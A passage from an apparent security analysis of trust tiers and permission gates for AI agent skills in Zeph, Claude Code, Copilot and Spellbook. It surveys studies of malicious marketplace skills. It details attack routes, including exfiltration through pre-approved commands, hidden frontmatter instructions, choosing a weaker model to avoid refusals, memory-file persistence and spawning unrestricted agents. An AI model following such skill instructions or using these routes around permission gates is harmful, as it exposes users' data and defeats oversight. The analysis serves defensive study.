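The registry protects only against the tools listed in it. It is empty when the gate is created, and other code must fill it. Users can also add servers while Zeph is running, and the code that adds them must update the registry each time. If it doesn't, a tool such as `filesystem_write_file` is in neither the denylist nor the registry, and in supervised mode the gate allows the call without prompting the user. Version 0.12.1 would have shown a prompt. The repaired gate is therefore weaker than the original for any tool missing from the registry, although it is much stronger when the registry is complete.

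The gate would be less fragile if it denied structured calls to unrecognised tools by default. On the older route, the gate in 0.18.5 refuses quarantined skills outright, and the reason given in the code comment is "unknown tool identity = deny". For structured calls, it permits any tool name it doesn't recognise. The gate effectively applies an empty allowlist to external tools it knows about and a denylist to everything else.

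So whenever the maintainer adds a native tool, somebody still has to decide whether it belongs on the denylist. Version 0.12.4 introduced a tool called `diagnostics`, which runs a Rust project's compiler checks and reports the errors. The tool can execute code, even though it sounds read-only, because Rust's build system can run a project's own build scripts during such a check. It is not on the 0.18.5 denylist. The gate stops a quarantined skill from using native tools to write a malicious build script, but the skill could lead the model to run one that was already in a project the user had downloaded.

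By August 2026, Zeph had also gained a search tool. According to the documentation for version 0.22.4 of Zeph's tools package, the tool is off by default and never fetches the pages it finds. A search query still sends text to an outside service, so a search tool belongs on a quarantine list for the same reason as `fetch`.

The gate allows reading by design, and quarantine would be of little use if the model could not read anything. The gate blocks the shell, the web tools and all registered external tools, so the model has few ways to send what it reads elsewhere. However, it checks only tool calls, not replies. If Zeph runs as a bot in a shared Slack or Discord channel, a skill could tell the model to open a private file and include part of it in the answer, where everyone in the channel would see it. Zeph removes recognisable credentials from text before the model sees it, which helps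 protect passwords and keys but not ordinary confidential documents.

The entry for `memory_save` stops the model from deliberately storing a quarantined skill's instructions for later sessions. But version 0.15.2, which introduced the registry, also made Zeph have a model summarise the conversation when some sessions end and store the summary for recall in later ones. Zeph does this without a tool call, so the gate doesn't check it, and the feature has no other connection to the trust system. If the model had repeated a quarantined skill's instruction during the conversation, the summary could carry it into a session where no quarantined skill is in use, which is the same persistence gap as before.

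Zeph already has a stricter alternative in its read-only mode. The documentation for version 0.18.2 lists six tools permitted in that mode: `read`, `find_path`, `list_directory`, `grep`, `web_scrape` and `fetch`. The gate refuses all other tools, and a test confirms that it refuses an external tool that is not in the registry. If Zeph applied this allowlist to quarantined skills and removed the two web tools, those skills would have only the four tools for finding and reading files.

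### One trust value for every call

The gate stores a single trust level, the effective trust, and applies it to every tool call without trying to determine which skill prompted the call. As of version 0.18.5, a tool call has an optional field for its caller's identity, but the trust check uses only the tool's name and one of its arguments.

This makes the gate simple, and in one respect safer, because a quarantined skill cannot bypass it by making its call look like the user's. But while the level is quarantined, the gate also blocks calls that the user requested directly, a drawback it shares with the low-water-mark rule.

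When several skills are active, their tiers must be reduced to one level before the gate can apply it. Zeph's core package, which runs the agent's main loop, does this outside the gate. The 0.22.2 documentation for Zeph's tools package lists an order of severity for the tiers and a helper function called `min_trust`, whose name suggests that it returns the less trusted of two tiers. If the core applies this function across all active skills, a trusted skill cannot lift the restrictions on a quarantined one. Each tier permits only tools that the tier above it also permits, so the lowest tier among the active skills permits exactly the tools that all of them may use.

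The gate does not enforce the low-water-mark rule. It accepts any level it receives, including one higher than the current level. One test sets the level to quarantined, then to blocked, then to trusted, and checks that each change takes effect. The rule would prevent the last change. The gate instead depends on the core program not to raise the level too early, and the persistence gap can arise if it does.

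The starting level adds to this dependence because a new gate is at the trusted level, so a component that creates one without setting the level gets no restrictions. The documentation for 0.22.4 gives quarantined as the default for the trust-level type, which is the cautious choice for a skill with no recorded tier, but the gate itself still starts at trusted in the versions with the registry.

### The guide and later releases

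The maintainer later moved the denylist into a shared package. The gate and a scanner that looks for skills claiming excessive powers can now use the same list, so an update reaches both. The move did not change the gate's logic, including suffix matching, the registry and the skipped permission policy. The code in version 0.21.4 still labels the shared list the "single source of truth", and the comment above it still gives the misleading example `filesystem_write_file`.

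Zeph's guide had its own copy of the list of tools that quarantine denies. In February 2026 it named `bash`, `file_write` and `web_scrape`, and it still did on 24 May, almost ten weeks after 0.15.2 had closed off external tools. By then the code was stricter than the guide, so a user who relied on the guide would have underestimated the protection. But the guide also presented `file_write` as a real tool name, so anyone who copied it into their own permission rule would have repeated the original mistake.

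Later releases added protections that don't depend on tool names. Version 0.17.1 let users assign a trust level to each MCP server. A server at the "sandboxed" level exposes only the tools the user has listed, which limits every skill in the session. By 0.20.1, Zeph could also use the isolation features of macOS and Linux to confine the tools it runs. If this isolation covers the process that performs a write, it can block the write regardless of the tool's name.

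### How far the case extends

Zeph's coverage gap occurred in published software, in a tier meant to stop untrusted skills from running shell commands and writing files. However, Zeph is a small project that has not reached version 1.0, and the package registry lists a single owner for its tools package. One such project cannot establish how common these faults are, and larger companies with security teams may avoid them.

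The faults came from ordinary maintenance. A tool's name didn't match the rule about it, new tools were added without new rules, and a fix for excessive prompts removed a safeguard that had compensated for gaps in the denylist. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because the maintainer wrote tests for the gate, checked skills for changes and quarantined unknown skills by default, which is more than the skill format requires. Any harness that identifies dangerous tools by name could fail in the same way.

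The changelog does not mention exploitation. It lists the repair for external tools under "Fixed", although the project has used a separate "Security" heading in other releases. An attack would have needed a user who had installed a harmful skill in quarantine and, for the external route, had also connected a suitable server. The attack would also have been hard to notice afterwards, because the gate did not distinguish a write that escaped quarantine from one that the user had requested.

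## Evidence from documentation: what skill permission settings enforce

Zeph publishes its source code, so anyone can check its gate. For a larger product such as Claude Code, the main public account of a permission setting is the vendor's documentation. The program may behave differently from its documentation, much as Zeph's guide kept listing a file-writing tool that did not exist. Documentation can still show whether the vendor intends a setting to restrict a skill, and the only permission field in the shared skill format is not intended to do so.

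### What allowed-tools grants

The Agent Skills specification defines allowed-tools as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run" and warns that support for the field may vary between agents. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) liked how short the specification was but called it "quite heavily under-specified", citing this field as one example.

When a skill loads in Claude Code, the model may use the skill's listed tools without a permission prompt during that turn. According to Anthropic, this permission ends when the user sends the next message. The model can also call any other tool, subject to the user's existing permission settings.

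Suppose the user keeps the meeting notes under Git, a version-control program, and the note-summariser's SKILL.md opens like this:

```yaml
---
name: note-summariser
description: Summarises the week's meeting notes
allowed-tools: Read Bash(git commit *)
---
```

The second entry covers shell commands that begin with `git commit`. If the user has the default settings and hasn't yet approved the file server's tools, the model's calls would go as follows.

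| Call | Turn that loads the skill | After the user's next message |
|---|---|---|
| Read a note | No prompt | No prompt |
| Run `git commit` | No prompt | Prompt |
| Change a file with the native writer | Prompt | Prompt |
| Change a file through the file server | Prompt | Prompt |

The field affects only one of these eight results, the commit in the first turn. Listing `Read` makes no difference because Claude Code already lets the model read files without asking. Omitting both file-writing tools makes no difference either, because the user sees the same prompts as in a session without the skill. If the user had approved file changes earlier in the session, the native write would go ahead without a prompt.

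An author can also pre-approve a script in the skill's folder. Claude Code fills in the folder's path in both the permission rule and the instructions in the skill's body, so the rule can match the exact command in those instructions. The model can then run the script without a permission prompt. The permission takes effect again whenever the skill loads, and by default the model can load a skill on its own.

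### How a grant came to look like a limit

The name "allowed-tools" suggests an allowlist, and Anthropic's early documentation encouraged that reading. In an older edition of its guide, which survives in Chinese translation, Anthropic introduced the field under a heading about restricting tool access. It recommended the field for skills that should not modify files and for security-sensitive work, and gave the example of a "safe-file-reader" that listed three tools for reading and searching.

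The central sentence in that edition, that Claude can only use the listed tools without asking for permission, could mean either that Claude can use nothing else or that it has to ask before using anything else. The current guide clearly describes the second. With default settings, the field in the safe-file-reader probably did nothing, since its tools only read files.

Other writers took the first meaning. Claude Ninja's *Allowed Tools* presents the field as a safety boundary that confines a skill to the actions its author has authorised. SkillShield (2026), a security guide, calls it a permission boundary and compares it to phone app permissions, which do restrict the app. Claude with Skills' *Lesson 03* correctly describes the field as a way to avoid prompts. A quick trial would not necessarily expose the mistake, because the first time the model tries an unlisted write, the user sees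 a prompt that looks like an enforced restriction.

At least one project, Correctless, has built safeguards on the mistaken assumption that any tool missing from allowed-tools is unavailable. Its *Disallowed-Tools Frontmatter* covers a collection of 32 skills for Claude Code. One of them, which audits a workflow, lists the file-writing tool only for certain paths in a reports folder. In Claude Code, that entry lets the model write to those paths without a permission prompt. The model can still write anywhere else the user allows, either in settings or when prompted.

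### Removing tools with disallowed-tools

In Claude Code, a skill can use the disallowed-tools field to prevent the model from using the listed tools while the skill is active. Anthropic (2026) announced the field in its notes for the week of 25–29 May, which cover versions 2.1.150 to 2.1.157. claudekit (2026) and vibecodehq both place it in version 2.1.152, published on 27 May. Correctless gives 2.1.150, but the other two sites were summarising one release, so 2.1.152 is more likely. The field is an Anthropic extension and is not part of the shared skill format.

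This restriction also ends with the user's next message. Ending early is a safeguard for a pre-approval, but it creates the persistence gap for a restriction, because the skill's text remains in the context after the tools become available again.

Mistakes in the frontmatter also have opposite effects on allowed-tools and disallowed-tools. Anthropic explains that Claude Code ignores unrecognised field names without reporting an error. If the frontmatter has invalid syntax, the skill still loads, but with no fields set. An author who misspells allowed-tools will see extra prompts and may notice the mistake. Writing "disallowed_tools" with an underscore leaves the tools unrestricted and produces no warning, as does using the correct name in a copy of Claude Code that predates the field.

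The field is a denylist, so it can also have the coverage gap. Correctless removes five native writing and editing tools from three skills that it classes as writing nothing. One of the three generates an HTML dashboard, and the maintainers note that it writes the file through the shell. This is harmless, since they know about it and want the dashboard, but it means the skill can still write files despite the restriction. The list also includes no external tools.

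Correctless has 117 automated tests for this feature, which check that the right text appears in the frontmatter. The maintainers acknowledge that the tests do not check whether Claude Code removes the tools. They expect allowed-tools to act as the fallback if that removal fails, but it cannot do so.

The bigger problem for quarantine is that the skill's author writes the field, so a malicious author would leave it out. A careful author can use it to guard against a model's mistakes. Anthropic's example is an unattended skill that should never stop to ask the user a question.

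For rules that must hold every time, Anthropic instead recommends hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs at certain events, such as before each file edit. A skill's author can define a hook in the skill's frontmatter, and it stays active from when the skill loads until the session ends. Such a hook therefore outlasts disallowed-tools, but the skill's author writes both.

### Deny rules and workspace trust

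Rules set by users and organisations take priority over anything in a skill. A deny rule overrides a skill's pre-approval, as does a rule that requires a prompt. Anthropic directs users who want to block a tool across all skills to add a deny rule to their permission settings. These rules also apply to the user's own work, so someone who denies file writing because of the note-summariser can't then ask the agent to edit a document.

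Two recent settings narrow the options further. Anthropic added one on 30 October 2026 that makes three native tools, `Write`, `Edit` and `NotebookEdit`, reject paths outside the session's working directories. As described, this setting would block the note-summariser's first attempt to change a file outside those directories, but not its second attempt, which goes through the file server.

The other setting, added on 6 November, makes Claude Code deny any call that would otherwise wait for the user's approval, including in subagents. The user's list of approved tools then works like an allowlist, except that tools that never needed approval still run. A skill's allowed-tools could also extend the list, because Claude Code doesn't prompt for pre-approved calls. An organisation can prevent this with a setting that accepts permission rules only from its administrators. Since version 2.1.282,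 Claude Code ignores allowed-tools in personal and project skills when that setting is on.

Many skills arrive inside code repositories, and Claude Code asks users whether they trust a new folder before it applies some of the folder's settings. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that a repository skill's allowed-tools field would take effect only after the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder. By October, Anthropic had changed the same guide to warn that Claude Code applies the field even when a script runs the program in a folder the user has never trusted. The two versions do not show whether the program changed or Anthropic corrected its description, but in either case a user relying on the July version would be wrong about the rule in October.

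Users can also reserve a skill for themselves, so that the model cannot load it on its own. If the model tries, Claude Code blocks the call and returns an instruction not to carry out the skill's steps by other means. Anthropic evidently expects that a model might try another route after a block. The harness enforces the block, but the warning against other routes is only an instruction to the model.

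### Commands inside skills, and skills synced from an account

Claude Code checks permissions for the shell commands it runs while loading a local skill. In most modes, the skill fails to load if any of these commands lacks permission. But Anthropic advises skill authors to avoid this failure by listing the command in allowed-tools, which means the file that contains a command can also approve it. The user's deny rules still apply, and a separate setting turns off this command execution for most skills.

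Claude Code does not run the commands in skills synced from the user's online account when the session runs on the user's computer. The model normally receives the command as plain text instead. The commands run in a cloud session because the session has its own isolated container. This rule dates from version 2.1.228.

This setting is the closest thing in Claude Code to a trust tier, because the harness decides how to treat a skill from its origin and the skill's author cannot change that treatment. But it applies only while the skill loads. Afterwards the model has all its usual tools, and the skill's allowed-tools entries still apply. An author could pre-approve a shell command and ask the model in the skill's text to run it, which would have much the same result if the model complied.

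Synced skills can also change during a session, because Claude Code checks the account about every ten minutes while the user is working and loads any edited version without a restart. Zeph would instead quarantine a skill whose text had changed.

### Running a skill in a separate subagent

A skill's author can set the skill to run in a subagent, a second agent with its own context. Claude Code gives the subagent the skill's text as its task, but not the user's earlier conversation. The author also chooses the type of subagent, which determines its tools. For example, the built-in Explore type has read-only tools for searching a codebase.

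This partly closes the persistence gap. The skill's text stays in the subagent's context, and the limits on the subagent's tools last as long as the subagent does. Only the subagent's summary enters the main conversation. The summary can still carry a harmful instruction, but the main agent would not have the full skill in its context for the rest of the session.

But the skill's author again makes these choices. If the author doesn't name a subagent type, Claude Code uses a general-purpose one. Anthropic says a subagent inherits every tool available to subagents unless its definition sets limits. Skills that run in background subagents get fewer tools, but the author can restore the full set by making the main session wait for the result. Claude Code's rewind command restores only files that the main conversation had already edited, so a background subagent's changes to other files stay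 on the disk.

### HiddenLayer's tests of skill frontmatter

Evans (2026), in *What's the 'Matter' with Skills?*, tested several frontmatter fields in Claude Code for HiddenLayer, an AI security company. He wrote a skill that summarised a web page, used allowed-tools to pre-approve a network command, and told the model to contact a second address afterwards. The user saw a permission prompt for the page but not for the second connection, which matches Anthropic's description of allowed-tools. Evans notes that other researchers had earlier seen a prompt in this situation, and he suspects that Claude Code changed in between.

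The user might not notice such a skill beforehand. Claude Code's menu shows a skill's name and description, but not the field where an author can add further conditions for loading it. Evans put instructions in that field and the model followed them. He found that visitors to two popular skill sites, ClawHub and skills.sh, could see most frontmatter fields only by opening the raw file. Another field hides the skill from the menu but still lets the model load it.

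Sometimes the model recognised the instructions as malicious and refused. Evans then used the frontmatter to select a less capable model at a low effort setting, and reports no refusals after that. He doesn't say how many attempts he made, so the result shows that the method can work but not how often. It also weakens any plan that relies on a strong model to reject harmful skills, since the skill's author may get to choose the model. If an organisation excludes weaker models from its approved list, Claude Code ignores any skill setting that selects them.

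Evans also found a route that needed no pre-approval. Claude Code normally asks before the model writes a file, but it made an exception for a project's memory files, which the model reads in later sessions. A skill could lead the model to save an instruction there, and the instruction still took effect after Evans deleted the skill. He also found that a skill with a pre-approved shell could have the model start a second copy of Claude Code with looser permissions.

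Claude Code did not assign the skills a trust tier, so none of this breaches one. Evans reports no response from Anthropic. Anthropic could defend the pre-approvals by citing its warning that a skill can grant itself broad access to tools, and its advice to review repository skills first. The exception for memory files is harder to defend that way, because a reviewer who checked allowed-tools would find nothing there.

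### Copilot's session options and Spellbook's written tiers

The command-line version of GitHub Copilot has separate options for permissions that people confuse in Claude Code. One option lists the tools that are available, another lists those that can run without approval, and a third lists those that Copilot must refuse. GitHub's example makes five tools available, for the shell, editing, viewing and two kinds of search. It pre-approves Git commands but denies `git push`, which uploads changes.

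The first option is a real allowlist, and in GitHub's example it leaves out the tools for web access and for starting arbitrary subagents. But the list applies to the whole session, so every skill the user loads gets the same five tools. GitHub also concludes that Copilot can't reach the internet in this set-up. That seems too strong, because the shell is one of the five tools and the approval for Git appears to include commands such as `git fetch`, which contact a server.

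Spellbook, a collection of skills for coding assistants, has a fuller system of tiers. axiomantic's *security-trust-tiers* defines five tiers, each with a list of tools, and instructs the main agent to choose one for every subagent that handles outside material. A subagent that reviews a stranger's code may read and search files and use Spellbook's security tools. One that examines suspicious content may only read files and write to a security log. As documented, this is stricter than Zeph's quarantine because it allows a subagent only the listed tools.

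The document is a skill, though, so its rules reach the model as text. The model has to recognise that they apply, choose the tier and start the subagent with the right tools. The rule that no subagent can raise its own tier is also only text. A harness could enforce the tiers by giving each subagent only the listed tools, but the document contains no code that does so. It marks some of its own safeguards, including the tool that cleans incoming text, "if available". Without enforcement elsewhere, Spellbook's tiers are only instructions, and the model could follow instructions in the hostile material instead.

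axiomantic does identify a serious gap. Spellbook has a tool that starts a new agent session with any prompt and none of the restrictions that skills impose, and the document calls it "a privilege escalation vector". In terms of the containment condition, one such tool in the permitted set makes nearly every effect reachable, however short the rest of the list is. Evans's second copy of Claude Code was the same route in a different product. Spellbook's remedy is to instruct the model never to use the tool because of outside content, and to log every use. It has similar written rules for workflow state, which persists between sessions and could carry a harmful instruction into a later one.

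### The settings compared

The table sets out how each setting is supposed to work.

| Setting | Who sets it | What it applies to | Unlisted tools | External tools | Subagents and later turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, allowed-tools | Skill's author | The skill, for one turn | Stay callable | Stay callable | Pre-approval ends at the user's next message |
| Claude Code, disallowed-tools | Skill's author | The skill, for one turn | Stay callable | Stay callable unless listed | Restriction ends at the user's next message; the field's description does not mention subagents |
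| Claude Code, deny rules | User or organisation | All skills and prompts | Follow the user's other rules | Blocked if a rule covers them | Continue in later turns |
| Claude Code, skill in a subagent | Skill's author | One subagent | Depend on the subagent type | Depend on the subagent type | Limits last until the subagent finishes |
| Copilot command line, list of available tools | User | The session | Unavailable | Unavailable unless listed | Lasts for the session; GitHub's example rules out arbitrary subagents |
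| Spellbook, quarantine tier | Main agent, following written rules | One subagent | Forbidden in writing | Forbidden in writing | A newly spawned session has no tier |

In Claude Code and Copilot, a skill's author sets the limits specific to that skill, while limits set by the user apply to the whole session. Neither product has a ready-made setting that lets a user restrict only the skill they distrust.

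A Claude Code user could roughly confine an untrusted skill to a short list of tools by defining a custom subagent with only those tools and preloading the skill into it. The skill could not then use a newly connected file server until the user added the server's tools to the list. The user would also have to stop the main agent, which has its full set of tools, from loading the same skill. The frontmatter field that stops the model from loading a skill on its own would not work here, because it also stops Claude Code from preloading the skill into subagents. A permission rule that denies the skill by name might work, if it doesn't also block preloading.

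## Evidence from marketplaces: what published skills can do, declare and have done

Many published skills only give advice, such as how to write in a certain style, so a trust tier has little to restrict in them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) estimates how many skills do more, based on 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub. It examines which of the agent's existing powers each skill would lead it to use, whatever the skill's author intended, whereas most earlier studies looked for malicious skills.

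### What published skills can do

About half of the skills showed evidence of using the shell, 35% of reading files, 31% of writing files, 31% of accessing the network, and 13% of accessing credentials such as passwords and keys.

To get these figures, the researchers had a language model read every file in each skill's folder and label the actions the skill appeared to involve. They then merged the model's 70 labels into eleven groups. Instructions counted as evidence along with scripts, so a written instruction to run a command could count as shell use.

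The researchers also had an agent run nearly all the skills in a sandbox. They recorded shell use for only 518, about one in twelve, and attribute the gap to a single session exercising few of the things a skill can do. The skills may not have caused the shell use even in these 518 cases, because in a smaller set of tests that included a control run, the agent always used the shell in the control run too.

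The sample leaves out the most popular skills, which already get plenty of scrutiny, and those that hardly anyone installs. One publisher accounts for 266 of the skills. The percentages therefore may not hold for either marketplace as a whole.

Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which built and operates the scanner, and the paper recommends the kind of assessment that the scanner performs. The company has not released its prompts, scoring rules or full results, and no outside party has evaluated the scanner. The authors read 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had classified as benign and found no malicious ones. They also repeated 89 scans and got the same verdict 84% of the time. Both checks covered only verdicts on malice, so there is less evidence that the capability figures are accurate.

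Even if those figures are off by a fair margin, they suggest a practical problem with quarantine. Zeph's repaired gate denies quarantined skills the shell, which about half of these skills appear to use. Users would have a reason to promote those skills, and promotion in Zeph gives a skill access to every tool.

A search for malicious skills would miss most of the skills that could do serious damage. The scanner classified 338 skills, or 5.4%, as malicious or suspicious. It also gave 1,621 skills a high or critical score for exposure, which reflects how much a skill can reach and how freely an agent might use it. It classified four in five of these as benign.

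### What authors declare

The shared skill format has only one field for tools, allowed-tools, which pre-approves the listed tools rather than restricting the skill to them. Only 770 (12.7%) of the 6,061 skills whose frontmatter the researchers could parse listed any tools. A harness could use such lists to set limits if authors reliably listed the tools their skills need.

Pandey and colleagues compared these lists with the capabilities their scanner had inferred, using the five categories that both could express. In 457 cases (59%), the list omitted something the skill could apparently do. In 304 cases, it included something the skill did not appear to need, and 157 skills had both errors. Only 166 lists matched. Skill authors tended to omit shell and network access and to list file reading unnecessarily. The researchers could not compare access to credentials because the lists have no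 term for it.

The overall figure of 59% depends on how much of the sample came from each marketplace. On ClawHub, 88% of the lists understated the skill, compared with 31% on skillsmp, even though skill authors on ClawHub filled in the field almost twice as often.

The comparison can also count an honest author's list as understated. An author who leaves out the shell so that the user sees a prompt before each command has used the field correctly, but the list still counts as understated. The opposite error, listing a tool the skill doesn't need, has a more direct effect because it removes a prompt.

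Studies of Android apps and browser extensions found that developers usually requested more permissions than they needed. The researchers attribute the difference between these developers and skill authors to enforcement. An Android app cannot use a permission it hasn't requested, so its developer has to list every permission it needs. But a skill can reach tools its author never listed, so an incomplete list causes the author no trouble. If a harness began to enforce the lists, authors would probably complete them quickly, and some would then request more than they need.

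### How many skills are vulnerable or malicious

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is often cited for reporting that 26.1% of skills are vulnerable. Later papers sometimes apply this figure to the wrong total. Li and colleagues, for example, write that the study scanned 42,447 skills and found vulnerabilities in 26.1%. The researchers collected 42,447 skills in December 2025, but they removed duplicates, very short skills, skills not in English and skills whose repositories no longer existed. They analysed the remaining 31,132 and flagged 8,126, which is 26.1% of the skills analysed but only 19.1% of those collected.

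"Vulnerability" here covers malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm without anyone intending it, because the scanner could not reliably tell these apart. The scanner first looked for suspicious patterns in the text and code, then had a language model judge each match in context. On 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of its flags were correct and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. Allowing for such errors and for variation between runs, the researchers estimated that the true share of vulnerable skills was between 23% and 30%.

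They also report "privilege escalation" in 11.8% of skills, but they use the term for skills that run commands as administrator, read credentials or request more access than their purpose requires. None of these behaviours involves getting past a tier. Their definition would include a skill that openly asks for administrator rights but might well exclude the note-summariser, which asks for nothing and relies on the user's file server.

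A second study with the same lead author, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looked for skills that do harm when run. The researchers collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skillsmp and another marketplace, skills.rest, and used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran these in isolated containers with fake credentials as bait, and 762 showed some sign of harmful behaviour. Two researchers reviewed each of the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The marketplaces have since removed all 157.

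That count is a lower bound, since each run lasted at most a minute. The researchers re-examined 413 of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the full set of unconfirmed suspicious skills would include nearly 80 more malicious ones. Most of the 413 also contained triggers that had not fired during the test, so the true number could be higher still. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

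Most of the harmful content was in prose. Of the 632 vulnerabilities in the 157 skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md files and 8.5% in executable code. Many of the vulnerabilities still involved instructions to download and run a program, which requires the shell or a similar tool. Others could work without one. One email skill instructed the model to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of outgoing messages and not to mention it to the user. If the user has connected a mail server through MCP, that instruction relies only on a tool the user wants the agent to have, so a denylist of shell and file tools would not block it.

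### The ClawHub campaign

ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. In early 2026 the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills looked like useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers or video summarisers, but their instructions included a false installation step in which Windows users were to download a program and Mac users were to paste a script into the terminal. Both led to malware that stole passwords and other credentials.

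When a user carries out such a step by hand, the model makes no tool call, so a tool gate cannot block it. If the model carried out the step instead, it would need the shell, and even the three-name denylist in Zeph 0.12.1 would have blocked a structured call to `bash`. A trust tier would therefore have stopped some of these infections but not others, so the campaign provides little evidence about trust tiers despite its size.

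According to The Hacker News, the only requirement for publishing on ClawHub at the time was a GitHub account at least a week old. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded by adding a reporting feature that automatically hides any skill with more than three separate reports. This helps later visitors only after several people have noticed a problem, and it does not remove copies that users have already installed.

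On 16 February, Koi updated its count to 824 malicious skills out of more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the marketplace had grown faster, so the malicious share fell from 11.9% to about 7.7%. Koi sells products that detect such skills, but a separate group, OpenSourceMalware, reported the same campaign, so Koi is not the only source for its existence.

Some malicious skills stayed available after the first clean-up. In a technical report, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills from major marketplaces, and at least eight malicious skills were still public at publication. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, blames a lack of isolation between a skill's logic and the agent's authority. It writes that a malicious skill, once installed, has complete control of the agent's identity,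 as it would in a harness without tiers.

| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | Skills judged malicious | 11.9% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Malicious or suspicious verdicts from a scanner | 5.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious payloads | 1.9% |
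| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Harmful behaviour when run, confirmed by two reviewers | 0.16% |

Differences in definition explain much of this range, and mass uploads explain some of the rest. Outside the main campaign, Koi found only six malicious skills, about 0.2% of the marketplace. One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious. A count of malicious skills may therefore depend mainly on how many copies one attacker has uploaded.

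### Instructions that changed after review

In June 2026 the security company AIR reported publishing a skill that passed review, then changing what the skill would lead an agent to do. The skill, called brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked AIR's account against the files on GitHub and found no malicious line in SKILL.md. The skill told the model to consult Stitch's online documentation, treat it as authoritative, install any missing software and avoid troubling the user with the details. This would be reasonable advice for a new software tool, but the documentation link led to a look-alike site that AIR owned.

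The link at first led to Google's real documentation, according to the German article *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner*. AIR replaced the page once many people had installed the skill. AIR could then have told their agents to download and run anything, but the demonstration collected only the user's email address. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody has independently confirmed that figure. The Hacker News pointed out that month that AIR was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills.

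The skill had also acquired a good reputation. AIR submitted it to a GitHub repository with about 36,000 stars, the site's measure of popularity, and the maintainers accepted it within days. One audit of a copy, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), rated it safe on 23 April and described the look-alike site as the vendor's own domain. Gen Agent Trust Hub rated the skill safe again on 2 May.

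AIR reports that every scanner it tried passed the skill. But in April ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) rated a very similar skill, Brand Frontend, suspicious because it might lead the agent to install packages or request a secret key, and its marketplace entry declared neither. It's unclear whether AIR wrote that skill too. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* page also warns that the skill gives the agent too much automatic authority to install software. ClawHub's scanner could raise this concern without information about who owned the linked site. But the same warning would fit many honest skills, so users might learn to ignore it.

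Zeph's hash check would not have caught the change, because SKILL.md stayed the same while the page behind the link changed. Quarantine would have worked better, because the repaired gate denies `fetch`, `web_scrape` and `bash`, so the model could not have used them to open the page or install anything. But if the user had promoted the skill after a clean review, the hashes would have matched and the model would have regained all three tools.

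An attacker may be able to gain control of agents through skills that other people wrote. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, AIR later found 925 live skills that relied on dead links, registered those links and gained control over about 134,000 agents. Sequoia has invested in AIR, so these numbers need independent confirmation. The weakness itself is plausible, because Pandey and colleagues found 75 skills that depended on a web host that an outsider might be able to take over.

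### Promoting a skill to a higher tier

Promotion lifts restrictions on a skill based on evidence about it, and the usual kinds of evidence did poorly in these studies. Skill authors rarely listed tools, and their lists were often incomplete. Popularity was little better. On skillsmp, the share of skills with signs of malice was 5.8% in the least popular group and 6.6% in the most popular. On ClawHub it fell from 4.6% to 2.0%, which gives some reason to trust widely downloaded skills there. But the more popular skills on both marketplaces also tended to have greater exposure, so a mistake about one of them could do more harm.

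A scanner's verdict depends heavily on its method. Pandey and colleagues' study checked skills by reading their files and by running them. At least one method flagged 336 skills as threats, but the two methods agreed on only 11 of them. A strict rule would also hold back many skills that may be harmless. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' study, a harness that refused to promote any skill matching a suspicious pattern would have held back about 26 other skills for each one confirmed as malicious.

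All of these counts also come from scans at one point in time, and *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) observes that earlier studies mainly treated skills as static. Because a skill can change after review, a promotion should apply to one version and lapse when the skill changes. Hashing the whole folder would detect changes to scripts and reference documents as well as SKILL.md, but not to software the skill downloads later. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 skills, 45% of their sample, relied on at least one outside component without specifying its version. A reviewer could pin those components to specific versions and copy any linked instructions into the folder. For links that must stay live, the harness could continue to deny web access after promotion or limit it to approved addresses.

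Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor write a profile of each skill's capabilities, with supporting evidence, and sign it for one version of the skill. They have not built such a system, and they acknowledge that a profile could miss things. A harness could use the profile to grant a skill access to only the few tools it needs. For example, the note-summariser's profile might justify letting it read notes and write one new file, but not use the shell or the file server's other tools.

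Reviewers could spend most of their time on skills with dangerous combinations of access. In the same sample, 397 skills had access to both credentials and the network, which together could let secrets leave the computer. The researchers consider that group small enough to review by hand. But reviewing each skill separately doesn't cover combinations that arise in a user's session, where two skills that are harmless separately, or one skill and a newly connected server, can together provide both kinds of access.

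### Looking for a real tier bypass

None of these studies or incident reports describes a skill that got past a trust tier in real use. The capability figures show what skills might lead an agent to do, and a skill that uses the shell may be doing what its user wants. The confirmed attacks caused harm or were meant to, but the reports do not describe a trust tier that they had to get past.

The closest cases are among the 157 malicious skills. Three of them used a Claude Code option that turns off permission checks. This removed a real safeguard, but one that applied to the whole session and did not depend on how much the user trusted the skill. Another skill, Lark Agent, came with a configuration file for an MCP server connected to the attacker's workspace. Because the skill supplied its own external tools, the result in a harness with trust tiers would depend on whether the gate covered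 a server that arrived with the skill.

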